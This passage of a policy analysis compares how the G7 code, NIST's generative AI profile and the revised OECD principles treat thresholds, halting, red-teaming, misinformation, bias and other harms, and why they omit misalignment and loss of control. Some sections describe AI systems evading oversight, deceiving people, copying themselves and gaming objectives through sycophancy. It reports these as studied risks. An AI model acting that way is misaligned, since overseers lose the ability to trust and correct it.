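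The appendix describes red teams drawn from the public, who bring varied experience and work best in large groups, and red teams of specialists in a field such as medicine or cybersecurity. Where specialists are scarce, they can check or improve prompts that the public has written. AI systems can also do part of the work, which may cost less than using people alone.

NIST warned that existing pre-deployment tests "may be inadequate" or may not match the conditions in which people will use a system. For instance, a model that passes a professional licensing exam is not necessarily reliable in that profession. These weaknesses also make it hard to choose a test score at which a developer should stop.

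### Thresholds and halting in NIST's profile

Only one of NIST's 212 actions contains the word "halt", and only one other contains "threshold". Under the latter, GV-1.3-002, organisations should set "minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria" and review them when making the "go/no-go" decision on whether to deploy a system.

A minimum performance threshold sets how well a model must do. For example, a bank might require its chatbot to answer 95% of questions about accounts correctly before launch. A capability threshold is more like an upper limit, because the worry is that the model can do too much. NIST came closer to a capability threshold at the end of the same sentence, where it wrote that approval thresholds should reflect measurements of "capabilities and risks". It also linked the action to the CBRN risk. A developer could read this as advice to set a limit on weapons-related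 abilities, but could equally comply by setting a rule about accuracy.

In action GV-1.3-007 of the profile, NIST suggests that organisations devise a plan to halt "development or deployment" of a system that poses "unacceptable negative risk". In the 2023 framework, NIST wrote that such work "should cease", but only in the introductory part. The idea is now among the suggested actions, where people who work through the tables will find it. But the new wording is weaker, because an organisation can devise a plan and never use it.

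Two other actions affect the decision. Under MS-4.2-005, organisations should verify and document that the results of public feedback exercises (which in NIST's usage include red-teaming) feed into go/no-go decisions. A manager could still ignore the red team's results, but that would leave a gap in the record. Under MG-1.3-001, organisations should "mitigate, transfer, or avoid" risks that exceed their tolerance. The 2023 framework also lists accepting a risk as a response, but NIST left that option out here. Organisations can still transfer a risk, for example by buying insurance, which may compensate victims without protecting them from harm.

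A company that followed all of NIST's suggestions under outcome 1.3 would have most of a stopping procedure: a test plan, thresholds for approval, a recent review of its risk tolerance and a plan for halting. NIST does not specify the level of risk at which to use them.

NIST's reason is based on its idea of *risk tolerance*, which the framework defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. This works for the bank, which loses customers if its chatbot gives bad answers, but much less well for weapons, because most of the people who would bear the risk have no part in the company's decision. NIST noted that laws and policymakers can influence tolerance, so a government could set the missing level. It also conceded that, as long as nobody knows how to specify tolerance well, such a framework might be "not yet readily applicable" in some settings. Frontier AI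 in 2024 was arguably one of them.

Companies may have a legal reason to write such things down anyway. *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, suggests that companies that adopt NIST's practices may be able to cite them in defence against claims of negligence, bias or copyright infringement. (The firm counts over 400 actions, which was true of the draft.) The same records could presumably hurt a company that set a threshold and then ignored it.

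### The OECD moves risk management to accountability

The OECD moved traceability and risk management from principle 1.4, on safety, to principle 1.5, on accountability, which it called "the most appropriate principle for these concepts". It had already argued in an earlier report, *Advancing accountability in AI*, that actors need to manage risks throughout a system's life to be accountable for it. Without traceability, a lender can hardly answer for refusing a loan, because it cannot reconstruct why its program did so.

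The move makes sense, because bias and privacy need risk management as much as safety does. But principle 1.4 no longer contains a duty for any named party. Responsibility is covered in 1.5, which makes AI actors accountable for respecting all the principles according to their roles. The OECD stressed that the principles belong together, so the duties still apply to safety, but a company that uses the principles as a checklist and looks only under "safety" will no longer find those duties.

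*The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024), an analysis for Digital Policy Alert, matched 74 regulatory requirements from around the world to the revised principles. The share under accountability rose by 8 percent, presumably meaning percentage points, to 32 percent. The share under safety fell by 7, and in Canada by 19. The shares changed because Giardini and Fritz followed the OECD in moving requirements such as risk assessment and monitoring from safety to accountability. No country had changed its laws. Measures of how much AI regulation deals with safety are therefore not directly comparable if some use the old principles and others the revised ones.

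The OECD also reworded the traceability duty, which should now allow people to analyse a system's "outputs" instead of its "outcomes", the word used in the 2019 text. (Giardini and Fritz give this change the wrong way round.) If a program refuses a loan, the refusal is the output, and the outcome may be that a family cannot buy a house. The new word is narrower, but it suits chatbots, whose makers can record the answers and usually can't see what people do with them.

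The duty to manage risk now includes "responsible business conduct", the OECD's term for the expectation that companies deal with harm they cause or contribute to, including through their suppliers and customers. The preamble to the G7's code had already referred to the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises. For AI, the OECD mentioned co-operation with suppliers of "AI knowledge and AI resources" and with users. A developer that buys labelled data might ask how the labelling firm treats its workers, and one that sells access to a powerful model might ask what the customer wants it for. The OECD has since followed the revised principles with guidance on due diligence, the steps a company takes to find and address such harm.

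Under the OECD's principle 1.5, risk management depends on actors' "roles, the context, and their ability to act". These criteria are vaguer than a threshold but more useful than the G7's "as appropriate", because they at least indicate what to consider. A frontier developer can retrain or withhold a model, so it is expected to do more than a company that rents the model.

### Which practices the texts share

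| Practice | G7 | NIST | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing risk throughout a system's life | yes | yes | yes |
| Records of data and decisions | yes | yes | yes |
| Information on abilities and limits | public reports | documentation and public reports | "meaningful information" |
| Independent testing and red-teaming | yes | yes | no |
| Sharing information on incidents | yes | yes | no |
| Protecting model weights | detailed measures | a threat to assess | no |
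| Programme to detect insider threats | yes | no | no |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | suggested | no | no |
| Protecting whistleblowers | no | yes | no |
| Plan to halt development | no | yes | no |
| Fixed capability threshold | no | no | no |

A hospital with scheduling software could carry out the practices common to all three texts just as well as a frontier laboratory could. Testing is not one of these practices, because the OECD gave developers no duty to test. It only included testing as a phase in its definition of a system's life and advised governments to consider controlled environments for it. This omission matters little in a short text addressed mainly to governments.

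The G7's detailed measures for protecting model weights suit its narrower audience, since few other organisations have weights worth stealing. Its lack of a plan to halt is harder to explain, because it wrote for the developers who might have to stop a training run. NIST included such a plan even though its guidance is for every kind of organisation, most of which will never train a large model.

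At the Seoul summit in May 2024, before NIST finished its profile, leading companies promised to set their own risk thresholds. On 29 July, three days after the profile came out, the OECD and its partners announced a public consultation on risk thresholds, according to the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page. The OECD had already finished revising its principles by then.

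## How did they treat false content, bias and other social harms?

Generative AI can also do harm through faked photographs, invented citations and sexual images of real people. The OECD responded mainly with two clauses on false information. The G7 asked developers to mark what their systems produce. NIST covered the most harms, with separate entries on privacy, bias, copyright, abusive images and several others.

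### Misinformation and free expression

The OECD addressed false content in two of its principles. Under clause 1.2(a), in the principle on rights, respect for human rights and democratic values now includes "addressing misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI". Clause 1.4(c), in the principle on safety, calls for mechanisms to "bolster information integrity".

The Recommendation does not define these terms, but NIST explained all three in its profile. *Misinformation* is false or misleading content that people produce or spread unintentionally, as when a student repeats a chatbot's invented statistic in good faith. *Disinformation* is produced or spread deliberately to deceive or cause harm, as when a campaign orders thousands of fake eyewitness accounts. *Information integrity* is a broader term, which applies when people can trace information to a source, check its accuracy, and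 tell fact from opinion.

The OECD attached respect for freedom of expression to both clauses. This caution is understandable because "addressing misinformation" could mean correcting a chatbot's errors or deleting what a government's critics write, and the Adherents range from Norway to Saudi Arabia. In its 2024 report to ministers, the OECD argued that addressing misinformation and protecting free expression support each other, since people need accurate and varied sources to exercise their freedom to seek and share information. That is convincing in the case of a voter who hears a faked recording of a candidate. It is less help to a company deciding whether its image generator should produce satire of a real politician that some viewers will mistake for a photograph. The clauses don't indicate which aim should take priority when the two conflict.

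The word "amplified" is also too narrow. It covers a recommendation algorithm that spreads a hoax written by a person, but not a chatbot that makes up a story. The OECD's report mentions both the creation and the spread of synthetic content, so the drafters probably meant to cover both.

### Why information integrity counts as safety

The OECD's 2019 safety principle covered malfunctions and unreasonable danger. A text generator that writes a persuasive false article on request has worked as designed, and the article need not injure anyone. The OECD made damage to public knowledge a safety problem too by adding clause 1.4(c) to the principle, on the grounds that misinformation and disinformation can harm democratic processes.

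This changes what a company or government can count as safety work. A developer that tests only for malfunctions now covers just part of the principle. But a government could report a watermarking law as progress on AI safety even if it had done nothing about dangerous capabilities or shutdown. The OECD sorts national policies by principle, so its figures would not distinguish such a law from work on either of those.

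NIST defined safety just as broadly. It linked each of its twelve risks to one or more of its characteristics of trustworthy AI. Ten of them, including information integrity and environmental impacts, are linked to "safe", and only harmful bias and intellectual property are not. There are good reasons for each link, but a label that applies to nearly every risk does little to help readers find the risks of severe physical harm.

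### Marking AI-generated content

The G7 concentrated on where content comes from. In Action 7 of its code, it asks developers to use content provenance methods "where technically feasible", a qualification the OECD later attached to information integrity. One such method is a *watermark*, a pattern in an image, recording or text that software can detect even if people can't. Developers can also attach a record of origin to the file.

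Under the code, this provenance data should identify the service or model that made the content, but need not identify the user. This protects anonymous political cartoonists, but it also means that a watermark will not lead investigators to the person who ordered a fake. Developers should also try to offer tools for checking whether their own systems made a piece of content. In action 10, the G7 encouraged them to work on shared standards, without which a newspaper might need a separate detector for every company.

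Provenance methods largely avoid the conflict with free expression because nobody has to decide what is true. For the same reason, they do little about falsehood itself. A watermark shows that a model made a picture of a flooded street, but not whether the street flooded. A genuine photograph with a false caption has no watermark. These methods also require the co-operation of whoever runs the model, and a propagandist can choose a model that adds no mark.

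NIST illustrated the danger of synthetic content with a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which went viral in May 2023 and briefly caused a drop in the stock market. A watermark could have helped, but only if the image generator had added one and traders had checked for it before selling. NIST also warned that propaganda images can be effective without being photorealistic. People who share a cartoonish image may already know that a machine made it.

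Content provenance was one of the four topics of NIST's working group, so the profile has many actions on it. Some of them cover whether the methods work, which the G7 code leaves out. Organisations should have policies for measuring the effectiveness of watermarking, cryptography and *steganography*, the hiding of information inside a file (GV-4.3-001). Such measurement could show, for example, whether cropping an image removes its watermark. Organisations should also work with their suppliers to develop measures of success, such as the number of incidents detected and the response times (GV-6.1-003).

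### Confabulation

Much false content comes from AI systems that nobody is misusing. NIST's term *confabulation* covers confident false statements, as well as answers that depart from the user's instructions or contradict the system's earlier output. In one of NIST's examples, a faulty summary of a patient's records leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. NIST also warned about invented citations and reasoning, which make readers more likely to trust a wrong answer.

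Most people call these errors "hallucinations". In a footnote, NIST reported that some commenters objected to this word and "fabrication" for attributing human characteristics to a machine. NIST counts that attribution as a risk itself. A user who thinks of a chatbot as a person might expect it to be more careful after making an error.

"Confabulation" only partly solves the problem, because it also describes something people do. Doctors use it for patients who fill gaps in their memory with false recollections they believe. It still suits a text generator better than "hallucination", which means a false perception, because a chatbot that invents a court case has not misperceived anything.

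The OECD and the G7 have no equivalent to NIST's entry on confabulation. The G7 listed disinformation among the risks to test for, but it mentioned misinformation only as a subject for research. A developer whose model regularly invents legal cases could comply with action 3 of the G7 code by reporting this as a limitation. Under the OECD's principle 1.4, systems should "function appropriately", which covers confabulation without describing it. NIST cited research that found legal confabulations to be "pervasive" in the leading models of the time. Confabulation was probably the most common failure of generative AI for ordinary users, and the G7 code was written for the companies best placed to reduce it.

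### From "bias" to "harmful bias"

The OECD replaced both "bias" in its list of risks and "inappropriate bias" in its advice on research with "harmful bias". It explained that the text should refer to harmful bias "rather than all bias", and gave as examples bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination, or that reinforces stereotypes and inequalities.

There is a technical case for the change. In statistics, a bias is any systematic skew in a result, and some biases are useful. For example, a good screening program flags breast cancer more often in women than in men because women get the disease more often. A duty to remove all bias would be impossible to meet, and trying to meet it would sometimes be dangerous.

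The drawback is that somebody now has to decide which biases are harmful. The OECD gives examples in its report to ministers but not in the Recommendation, so a company that reads only the principles has to decide without them. A company could also now argue that a bias is harmless, whereas before it could only dispute the bias. For example, if its speech recogniser makes twice as many errors with one regional accent, it might argue that customers with that accent lose nothing because they can type instead.

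NIST acknowledged this difficulty in a footnote. Calling something a harm implies comparing it with a baseline, and people may disagree about the right baseline for disparities between groups. NIST therefore highlighted cases in which a person ends up worse off than they would be with no AI system at all. This test is clear but demanding. For example, a translation service that is excellent in English and mediocre in Welsh might leave Welsh speakers better off than before while widening the gap between them and everyone else. In its main text, NIST treated such gaps as a concern and warned that they could contribute to discrimination.

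Despite the narrower wording, the OECD maintained its commitment to equality elsewhere. Principle 1.2 still includes non-discrimination, fairness and social justice, and the OECD moved "non-discrimination and equality" from the middle of the list of values to the front. The G7 also used "harmful bias" in its list of risks and in action 11, where it encouraged developers to manage the quality of their training data.

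Better data may not be enough to prevent bias in generative systems. NIST reported that when asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers or judges, image generators showed too few women, members of racial minorities and people with disabilities. Some had trouble avoiding stereotypes even when the user explicitly asked for something else. NIST grouped bias with homogenisation, in which outputs become too similar. If developers train new models on such outputs, rarer kinds of content can disappear, a process called *model collapse*.

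### Other harms

| Harm | OECD (2024) | G7 | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children, or of adults without consent | no mention | no mention | separate entry |
| Loss of privacy | in the title of principle 1.2 | testing, published policies, data safeguards | separate entry |
| Copyright infringement | a risk to manage | "appropriate safeguards" | separate entry |
| Environmental damage | an aim of principle 1.1 | research and mitigation | separate entry |
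| Violation of labour rights | a risk to manage | no mention | no entry |
| Faulty third-party components | co-operation with suppliers | no specific measure | separate entry |
| Over-reliance and emotional attachment | no mention | no mention | separate entry |

**Sexual imagery** is the most serious omission from the G7 code, which mentions "protecting children and vulnerable groups" only as a research priority. The code should have addressed this risk to developers of image generators, who control both the training data and the filters. NIST reported that several widely used training datasets contained hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse, and that models can produce such images even after training on clean data. It noted that synthetic images also harm real children by taking up the time of people searching for actual victims. It recommended that organisations have policies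 and mechanisms to prevent their systems from generating this material (GV-1.4-001). The OECD's omission is easier to defend, since its principles name few specific kinds of content and include human dignity among the values they protect.

On **privacy**, the G7 suggested training and testing methods to keep models from divulging confidential or sensitive data. NIST noted that a model can also combine scattered facts and correctly infer something about a person that appeared nowhere in its training data. For example, it might infer someone's illness from their shopping habits and appointment times, even if medical records were removed from the data. Wrong inferences can also cause harm, for example if an employer believes them.

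All three bodies avoided the central dispute over **copyright**, whether developers need permission to train on protected works. The OECD added intellectual property to its list of risks because concern about it had "increased dramatically" with generative AI. The G7 encouraged safeguards to respect copyright, but a developer who believes that training is lawful can follow that advice without changing anything. NIST wrote that risks may arise where a use "is not a fair use" (fair use is the American exception for certain unlicensed copying) and noted that the legal debate was continuing. Voluntary guidance could hardly have settled a question before the courts, but it could have asked developers to disclose which protected works they had used. NIST did suggest documenting the origin of training data, while "balancing the proprietary nature of training approaches".

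The OECD's **environmental** change was small. Principle 1.1 already included "protecting natural environments", and the OECD added "environmental sustainability" to the aims at the end. Its report discussed energy, water, greenhouse gases and discarded equipment, and argued that people should read the principle as an endorsement of energy-efficient AI, but none of that is in the principle itself. The G7 asked developers to manage "environmental and climate impacts" but did not specify what to measure.

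NIST quoted an estimate that the carbon emissions from training one large language model can equal those of 300 return flights from New York to San Francisco. The paper it linked to dates from 2019, before the models the profile mainly covers, and NIST conceded that there was no agreed method of estimating these impacts. Its finding that generating text uses more energy than classifying it is more useful, because companies can act on it by, for example, using a classifier instead of a chatbot to sort emails into folders.

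Only the OECD listed **labour rights** among the risks that AI actors should manage. It had named them in 2019 among the values to respect, and added them to the risks in 2024. NIST mentioned effects on the labour market and noted that few studies had examined generative AI's effects specifically, but it had no entry on the subject. The G7 mentioned workers only as people to train in the use of AI. The gap is notable because developers of frontier models hire many people to label data and review disturbing content.

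NIST warned that when a product combines many **third-party components**, it can be hard to find out which one caused a fault. Tests may also be unreliable, because common test datasets contain wrong labels. NIST therefore advised organisations to assess their suppliers and to write the right to evaluate a supplier's processes into their contracts (GV-6.1-006). The G7 didn't cover this, an omission that matters less here because the developers it addressed are usually the suppliers. But those developers also buy data, and a poisoned dataset could affect every product built on their models.

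### People who trust or love a chatbot

In its final version, NIST cut the draft's phrase on misaligned goals from the entry on Human-AI Configuration. The entry includes *automation bias*, the tendency to defer too readily to a machine. A radiologist who has seen a program read a hundred scans correctly may stop looking closely at the next one. NIST observed that people can come to rely on systems more as the systems become more reliable. A better model therefore does not necessarily reduce the danger, because it makes fewer errors but people are less likely to catch them.

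The opposite of over-reliance is *algorithmic aversion*, when experts distrust a useful system and deprive themselves or others of its benefits. NIST was right to include it, because an organisation that only warned staff against over-reliance could lead them to ignore good advice.

NIST was much briefer about emotional entanglement. It said in one sentence that there "may" be concerns and that these could involve psychological harm. In another entry, it reported that people disclose mental health problems to chatbots and react badly to unhelpful replies when they are distressed. A developer would have to combine the two passages to see the full risk that someone in a crisis will turn to a chatbot they have come to depend on.

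NIST's optional scheme for grouping the risks places Human-AI Configuration, which includes emotional attachment to AI systems, under "misuse by humans (or malicious use)". But a lonely person who becomes attached to a companion app has not misused it. The app may even be working as its maker intended, if the maker earns more when people keep talking to it.

The OECD and G7 texts come closest to addressing emotional attachment to chatbots in their provisions on disclosure, which aim to let people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Disclosure protects people who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a human, but many users of companion apps become attached even though they know they are talking to an AI.

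### Did frontier risk crowd out present harms?

Sorting the risks that each body listed gives a rough idea of their priorities.

| List | Severe physical or security dangers | Social harms | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7: seven risks to test for | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| NIST: twelve risks | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| OECD: six examples of risk in principle 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The first column contains weapons, cyberattacks, physical systems, self-replication and chain reactions for the G7; weapons and information security for NIST; and "safety" and "security" for the OECD. NIST's two "other" risks are confabulation and third-party components. Some items could go in a different column. Weapons come first in NIST's list only because it is alphabetical, so the order has no significance.

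Critics argue that attention to frontier AI comes at the expense of people whom AI already harms. *Nature* took this view in a June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, arguing that talk of AI destroying humanity suits technology companies and hinders regulation of existing harms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had the opposite complaint about NIST's draft, which mentioned misaligned goals only in an entry about users.

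The G7's list gives some support to *Nature*'s argument, and the missing clause on sexual imagery adds to it. But the G7 also devoted action 7 to marking AI content and action 11 to bias, privacy and copyright. The OECD and NIST texts fit the institute's complaint better. The OECD kept its 2019 commitments on equality, privacy and labour and added several more, but it reduced the debate on losing control to one clause that doesn't mention it. NIST gave social harms four times as many entries as severe dangers. The wording of guidance cannot show how governments divided their money and staff.

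Privacy and AI safety groups sometimes work together. *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, a report by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that dozens of these groups signed a joint statement in July 2025 urging the White House to put people's environmental and social needs ahead of the technology industry's wishes.

### The order to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change

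In its *2025 AI Action Plan* of 23 July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. The law firm Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan* summarises the reasoning as a defence of free speech, under which AI should reflect objective truth and not an ideological agenda. The OECD had already seen the same tension between free expression and action against misinformation, and kept both in its text.

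The White House plan still addresses some forms of false content and bias. Paul Hastings notes that it treats malicious deepfakes as a growing threat, especially as fabricated evidence in court. The plan also recommends that the government buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias". The White House meant political slant, whereas NIST's "harmful bias" mainly concerns how systems treat or portray different groups of people.

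By December 2026, NIST had not published a revised framework. NIST describes a new version as "in progress" in a notice on the web version of its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). Its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified on 30 September 2026, was previously titled "artificial intelligence" but still lists the framework under its old name.

NIST has meanwhile done other work under the plan. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, announced a report on handling attacks on "super intelligence" (SI) systems and harm from their misuse, malfunction or "unintended actions". The report draws on a May workshop with more than 400 participants.

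The revision could be fairly small if NIST follows the instruction literally. The framework's executive summary mentions the planet, sustainability and equitable outcomes, but not misinformation or climate change. The instruction most clearly covers a heading in the Govern function that prioritizes workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. If NIST reads the instruction more broadly, it could also remove the passages on sustainability and unequal outcomes.

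NIST has not changed the generative AI profile, which the instruction does not name. Applying the instruction to the profile would require far more extensive changes. The profile's entry on information integrity relies on the concepts of misinformation and disinformation, so NIST would have to rewrite it. Most of the actions on provenance could stay, because they concern where content came from, not whether it is true. The entry on environmental impacts discusses carbon emissions without using the phrase "climate change".

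The instruction does not affect the other two texts, both of which the United States endorsed. The OECD's principles still cover misinformation, and the G7 code still calls for developers to direct their work towards "the climate crisis".

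## Were the missing ideas available, and why were they left out?

The OECD, the G7 and NIST could have found wording for misalignment, loss of control and capability thresholds in other documents from the same months, some of which the drafters' own governments had endorsed. None of the three bodies explained the omissions, so it is harder to establish why they left these ideas out.

### What the same governments agreed elsewhere

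The UK's AI Safety Summit opened two days after the G7 published its code. All seven G7 countries and the EU endorsed the summit's statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it, governments warned of both deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional.

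The word "unintended" covers a system that gets out of control without anyone misusing it. "Alignment with human intent" is close to what AI researchers mean by alignment, unlike the OECD's "values-alignment", which referred to human rights programmes. The phrase doesn't specify whose intent counts. A model that does what a terrorist wants is aligned with the terrorist's intent, so the governments still needed to mention misuse separately.

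The governments at Bletchley set no thresholds and only encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities. But they had put control and alignment into a diplomatic text, and most of the OECD's Adherents endorsed it, either individually or through the EU. Of the 46 countries that had signed up to the OECD Principles by December 2023, 19 endorsed the Declaration in their own name, and another 18 belong to the EU, which endorsed it as a body. The other nine, including Norway, Mexico and Egypt, did not endorse it at the time, though New Zealand joined in October 2024. China and India endorsed the Declaration too, although neither had signed up to the OECD Principles.

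The next summit, the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, went further on both subjects. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by getting round its safeguards, deceiving or manipulating people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They also acknowledged the need to prevent the "misuse or misalignment" of models that can act with a high degree of independence.

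"Propensity" is a useful addition because it distinguishes what a model tends to do from what it can do (its capability). A model might be able to copy itself to another server but never try, while a less capable one might try at every opportunity and fail. The G7 asked developers to look for self-replication without distinguishing the ability from the tendency.

The ministers made their statement 19 days after the OECD adopted its revision, so the OECD could not have copied it. NIST could have, because the United States was one of the 27 countries that made the statement and NIST published its profile two months later.

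### Thresholds in the Seoul commitments

The summit also produced a stopping rule, which the G7 and NIST guidance lacked. It was part of a set of commitments that sixteen companies made, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu, and that the British and Korean governments announced. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy titled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

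Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless it reduced them. It would check whether a model had crossed a threshold and how close it was, explain how it had chosen the thresholds, and give examples of situations that would cross them. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if nothing could keep the risk below a threshold.

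The companies' commitment has three parts that are missing from the G7's statement that some development is "not acceptable": a threshold that the company sets in advance, a duty to check whether a model has crossed it, and a consequence if it has. The companies also agreed that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold, which rules out a standard as loose as "substantial risks".

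The companies still choose their own thresholds. They promised to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but nobody else has to approve the thresholds. The commitments also don't mention misalignment or loss of control, so a company could set thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks but none for a model that evades its operators.

The ministers also planned to identify thresholds with companies and researchers before the next summit, in France. A British government announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described this as the first time that countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. By the summer of 2024, the idea of thresholds was accepted, but no values had been agreed. NIST could have recommended, without supplying any numbers, that developers set thresholds, as the companies had just promised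 to do.

### What the scientists said about control

In the same month, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the interim report that the Bletchley summit had commissioned, the *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024). It was the work of 75 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations, but it is a weaker precedent because no government endorsed its contents. Its disclaimer states that it does not represent the views of any government that supported it, and the ministers in Seoul merely noted its publication.

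The experts described loss of control as a possible future situation in which people could not "meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even after it had become obvious that the agents were doing harm. They reported broad agreement that the systems known at the time were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of this. They disagreed about later systems. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. More discussion was unlikely to settle the matter because there was no accepted method for estimating the likelihood.

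The mathematical evidence they reviewed supported MIRI's argument that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, at least for idealised agents that can plan well. But most of this work assumes that the agent's goal is picked at random. Developers have considerable influence over what their systems learn to pursue, so the results may not apply to those systems.

The experts also drew evidence from widely used chatbots, whose sycophancy gets them better feedback. They treated this as "gaming" an objective, which means meeting it in a way the developers had not intended. They also pointed out that permanently losing control of a system is not necessarily catastrophic, since computer viruses have spread beyond anyone's power to recall them and the internet still works.

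A drafter could have used this report for its careful definition of loss of control, which didn't exaggerate the danger, or as a respectable reason to wait.

### The EU puts the Bletchley phrase into law

The EU included the Bletchley phrase in the AI Act, which it published on 12 July 2024, two weeks before NIST finished its profile. The phrase is in a recital, a numbered paragraph that explains the purpose of an EU law but creates no duties of its own. According to *Recital 110*, "international approaches" have identified a need to pay attention to certain risks. The first risks listed are in the Bletchley wording, unchanged, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

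Eight months after diplomats agreed on the phrase, legislators found it precise enough to explain part of a statute. The recital covers only models that pose systemic risks, so its audience is closer to the G7's than to the OECD's.

In 2025 the EU followed the Act with a code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the code's safety chapter requires providers always to assess four risks: CBRN threats, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must reduce it and reassess it until it is acceptable.

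In a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the independent experts who led the drafting call the code a "voluntary tool" for complying with the AI Act and explain that the safety chapter is for providers of the most advanced models. A company can decline to use the code but still has to comply with the Act, so "voluntary" has a different meaning here than in the G7 code.

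Guidance for companies can include loss of control among the risks to assess, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, without first settling how likely it is. The EU's code does this, but it came too late to show what anyone should have written in 2023.

### What the record supports

Terms for at least control and alignment were therefore available to the drafters, and the governments behind them had no general objection to using those terms. Four explanations for the omissions are plausible, each based partly on documents and partly on guesswork.

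| Explanation | What the record shows | What has to be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Need for consensus | Delegates of some 46 governments took part in the OECD's revision | That any of them objected to naming loss of control |
| Inherited vocabulary | The OECD and NIST organised their work around existing lists of qualities | That the lists led drafters to leave out a system's aims |
| Demonstrated risks only | NIST had a rule about empirical evidence | That NIST cut its phrase on misaligned goals because of the rule |
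| Division of labour | NIST issued separate guidance on misuse on the day the profile came out | That anybody had assigned misalignment to another body |

### Consensus among 46 governments

Diplomats often reach agreement by removing whatever any government objects to, so they have more to remove when more governments take part. The OECD's Adherents also had unequal stakes in frontier AI. Habuka and Socol de la Osa note that most companies developing advanced AI are based in G7 countries. The government of Peru or Iceland could reasonably have asked what it was supposed to do about frontier models that nobody in its country was building.

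China and the United States both accepted the phrase "issues of control" in the Bletchley Declaration, so it is hard to believe that the phrase was too controversial for the OECD, whose members are much more alike.

Comparing the Bletchley Declaration with the OECD Recommendation isn't quite fair, though, because governments risk less by endorsing a declaration than by adopting a Recommendation. At Bletchley they mostly affirmed concerns and resolved to co-operate. The OECD reports on how governments are applying each of its principles, so a clause on alignment would have obliged them to show what they had done about it. A government might well share a concern but not want to report on it. The OECD could still have avoided the reporting obligation by mentioning loss of control in the preamble, which gives the reasons for the Recommendation but doesn't commit governments to any action.

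Paragraph 51 of the OECD report also casts doubt on the idea that a government struck the words out at the last minute. It cites the debate about losing control but already proposes a clause that doesn't mention it, so the wording had been softened before ministers saw the text. Whoever chose the wording may have expected objections and avoided them in advance, which would leave no trace. They may equally have thought "undesired behaviour" was the better legal phrase because it covers more.

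The need for consensus explains even less about the NIST and G7 texts. NIST didn't need any other government's agreement. The G7 needed its members to agree, but consensus would explain the omission only if those members had rejected on Monday the ideas they endorsed at Bletchley later that week. Haste is a better guess for the G7, since its negotiators had about five months and may not have had the Bletchley wording available.

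### A vocabulary of qualities

The language of trustworthy AI consists mostly of adjectives for qualities a system should have, such as robust, secure, safe, transparent and fair. Testers can check for many of these qualities. For example, they test robustness by changing the conditions and seeing whether the system still works.

A system can be robust and secure and still have the wrong aim. Suppose that a warehouse robot has learned in training to move as many boxes as possible, when its owners wanted it to fill orders. It may work in the heat and in the dark, and nobody may be able to hack into it, but it will still move the wrong boxes, and its robustness will make it harder to stop. NIST's list also includes validity, which this robot lacks. A system is "valid" only if it does what its users need, and a test in the warehouse would show that the robot doesn't. But the test works only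 if the robot behaves the same way during it as at other times, and people doubt that more capable systems would.

The old lists probably shaped the new texts. The OECD went through its 2019 principles one at a time, and NIST linked every risk in its profile to at least one of its characteristics of trustworthy AI. An idea that fit no existing heading had to go under one anyway or be left out. NIST's draft put misaligned goals under "Human-AI Configuration", where they didn't fit, and NIST later removed them.

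The G7 code, too, included what was in its sources and little else. Habuka and Socol de la Osa find that it "builds upon and aligns closely with existing policies across G7 members". Its one line on uncontrollable AI, about models that copy themselves, came from promises companies had made to the White House.

Still, the vocabulary did not force the omissions. At Bletchley, governments called for AI that is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" and wrote about alignment a few paragraphs later. The OECD had already included aims in its definition of an AI system, with the words "implicit objectives". Habit probably explains why few people noticed the omissions, but it doesn't explain why NIST removed a phrase that was already there.

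### Only demonstrated risks

NIST's requirement of empirical evidence is the only stated rule among the three bodies that could explain an omission. The scientists' report gives that rule some support, at least for loss of control. If experts broadly agreed that current systems posed no significant risk of it, an agency writing for banks and hospitals had little reason to cover it at length.

The same DSIT report undermines the rule as an explanation for why NIST left out misalignment. It describes gamed objectives as something researchers had observed, and loss of control as a possible result in future systems. NIST could have done the same by including an entry on gamed objectives and a sentence about loss of control.

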